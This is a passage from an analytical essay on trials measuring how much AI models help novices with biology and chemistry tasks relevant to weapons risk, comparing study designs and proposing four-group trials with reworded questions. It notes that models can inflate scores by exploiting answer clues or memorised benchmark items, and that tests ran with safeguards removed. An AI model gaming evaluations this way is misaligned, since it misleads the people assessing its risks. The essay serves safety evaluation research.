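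The best evidence of practical help comes from the cell-growing task, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. With more than eight weeks, people who got further and worked faster with AI might eventually finish, but this trial was too short to show that.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
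|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Questions and coding | Laboratory work |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours in all |
| People | 57 novices, ten of whom answered all the written questions | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Assignment | Alternating for ten people, random for 47 | Random for all |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | Completing three tasks |
| Without AI | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With AI | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
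| Increase in success rate | About 3.5 times (2.4 to 5.3) | 1.42 times on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

The larger benefit on written tasks can't be due to better models, because both studies mainly used models from the same three companies in mid-2025. Nor can it be due to refusals, since Active Site had the safety classifiers switched off.

Low statistical power explains why Active Site couldn't confirm a modest benefit, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. If AI had made people three and a half times as likely to complete the core tasks, about 18 of the 77 people with AI should have finished, but only four did. So the benefit in the laboratory was probably smaller, although the two ranges overlap slightly.

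Lack of manual skill can't be the only thing that held people back, and errors by the models probably did too. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and judgement that text can't convey. This has some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But growing cells depends heavily on that kind of skill, and it was the task with the clearest benefit from AI. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which a good model ought to help with, yet the AI group did no better at it. In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

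Another explanation that hasn't been ruled out is that a benchmark question leaves the novice with less to do. An expert has already noticed the relevant symptoms, described them in the right terms and listed the possible answers, and the novice can paste all this into a chat window. In the laboratory, the novice has to realise that the cells look wrong, describe them and judge whether the advice worked. Many participants didn't make full use of the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

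The participants may also have differed in how well they used AI. Some of Zhang's participants had experience testing language models, while Active Site's took a four-hour course. More use of AI did not clearly predict success in growing cells, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship. The novices' knowledge of biology is a less convincing explanation. Half of Active Site's participants studied biological subjects and might have had less to gain from AI, but Zhang's coding tasks also went to people with science backgrounds, and AI raised the average score on one of those tasks from 16.7% to 77.8%.

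Shortcuts could also have widened the gap. A model that picks the right answer from a clue in the question's wording can raise a novice's test score, but this shortcut doesn't help the novice save dying cells in the laboratory. One of the main advantages of this kind of trial is that laboratory results have no answer key that could leak.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same people both kinds of task. If Active Site's participants had also answered VCT questions with their assigned tools, the results would have shown whether people who gain a lot on written questions gain little in lab work.

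### Company trials with stronger models

Few developers run uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed only one of seven companies, Anthropic, as having reported one. The list evidently covered recent models, since it omitted OpenAI's 2024 trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those using only the internet, but acknowledged that written plans are an imperfect proxy for actually acquiring a weapon.

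Anthropic has since repeated such trials with more capable models, and in April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview. Participants with doctorates in biology used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic found critical shortcomings in every plan. In another trial, people wrote a protocol for challenging but published virology work. *Section 2*, an online summary of the report, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. These figures compare models with each other, not with ordinary tools. Opus 4.6 is probably not less helpful than its predecessor, so a difference of one failure may be mostly luck.

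For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes three exercises from that June, which differ a good deal in what they can show:

| Exercise | People with the model | People without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Seven chemists with doctorates | Three chemists with doctorates | Significant uplift, rated moderate overall |
| Catastrophic biology scenarios | Five teams of three | None described | Teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps |
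| Protecting a crop from disease | Six teams of two | None | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

Only the chemistry exercise compares people with and without the model. A control group of three can reveal a very large effect, but one unusually good or bad chemist would shift its average a long way. In the biology exercise, the teams themselves estimated the uplift, which people don't always judge well. In the Active Site trial, the AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

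Anthropic considered the crop exercise its strongest sign that a model might help create new biological weapons, because access to the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because two generalist teams would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five if all six teams had been equally good. Graders also estimated that the work, which took 16 hours in the exercise, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That would be an enormous saving, but nobody did the work without AI to test the estimate.

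In OpenAI's laboratory work from December 2025, a model proposed improvements to a standard DNA-cloning procedure. This is useful evidence about the model's own ideas, but it doesn't measure how much better people do with the model's help.

The trials with the strongest designs used models from mid-2025, while the trials of newer models had few participants and often no control group. Models have become much better since Active Site's trial, so today's models could help a novice by more than that trial's upper estimate of 2.62 times.

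### Combining uplift trials with altered tasks

To claim that Mythos 5 closed the gap between generalists and specialists, Anthropic would have needed teams of both kinds without AI, to show that there was a gap. The same four-group design could test whether the help people get from a model depends on leaked answers or shortcuts. Researchers would give people with and without AI either the original tasks or altered ones. Here is an invented example with reworded questions:

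| | Original questions | Reworded questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| People with AI | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Uplift | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |

Statisticians call the 15 points in the bottom right corner an interaction, because the effect of having AI depends on the version of the task. It is calculated in the same way as the excess drop, but with people using AI in place of the model. Here, half the uplift disappears when the wording changes. If the model had memorised the original questions, that half would be of little use to an attacker with a new problem.

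An interaction, like an excess drop, doesn't show what caused it, and it is hard to interpret when scores are already close to the minimum. Novices who score 5% without AI, as on VCT, can hardly score any lower, so researchers would need easier questions or participants with some training.

The uplift could also be larger on the altered questions. If the originals are online, people without AI may find the answers there, as some of Zhang's participants could have done. Altered questions would remove that advantage and show help from the model that the original test missed.

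Researchers could also remove the questions and show both groups only the answer choices, as in the WMDP audit. If people with AI still did well and people without it scored at chance, the model would be supplying answers from clues or memory, or by working out the missing question. Real laboratory problems don't come with a list of possible answers to work from.

The main obstacle is the number of people needed. In the example, a simple trial with the original questions would need about 80 people, answering one question each, for an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point uplift. The four-group trial would need about 1,200 for the same chance of detecting the 15-point interaction. Splitting the same number of people into four groups instead of two halves the size of each group, and the interaction estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two, so its variance is about four times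 as large. The interaction is also half the size of the uplift, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Together, these differences multiply the required number by about 16.

This loss of precision appears in Active Site's results. Hong and colleagues estimated how strongly traits such as reasoning ability predicted success in growing cells, and whether each trait changed the effect of AI. The intervals for these interactions were about twice as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as the intervals for the traits themselves. Halving the width of the interaction intervals would take about four times as many participants, or more than 600 people for eight weeks.

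Written tests are much cheaper. If each person answered 20 different questions, five in each of the four conditions, about 60 people could supply the 1,200 answers. This assumes that the effects of AI and of the rewording don't vary much from person to person. The order of the conditions should be random, so that what people learn from the model doesn't always help them in the same condition.

Researchers could reduce the cost further by testing the model and unaided people on the altered questions first. About 80% of Zhang's participants asked a model directly for an answer at least once, so an excess drop in the model's score would probably affect the people who rely on it. If the excess drop were large, researchers could then run the four-group trial to measure how much of it people can make up for by checking the model's answers and looking things up themselves.
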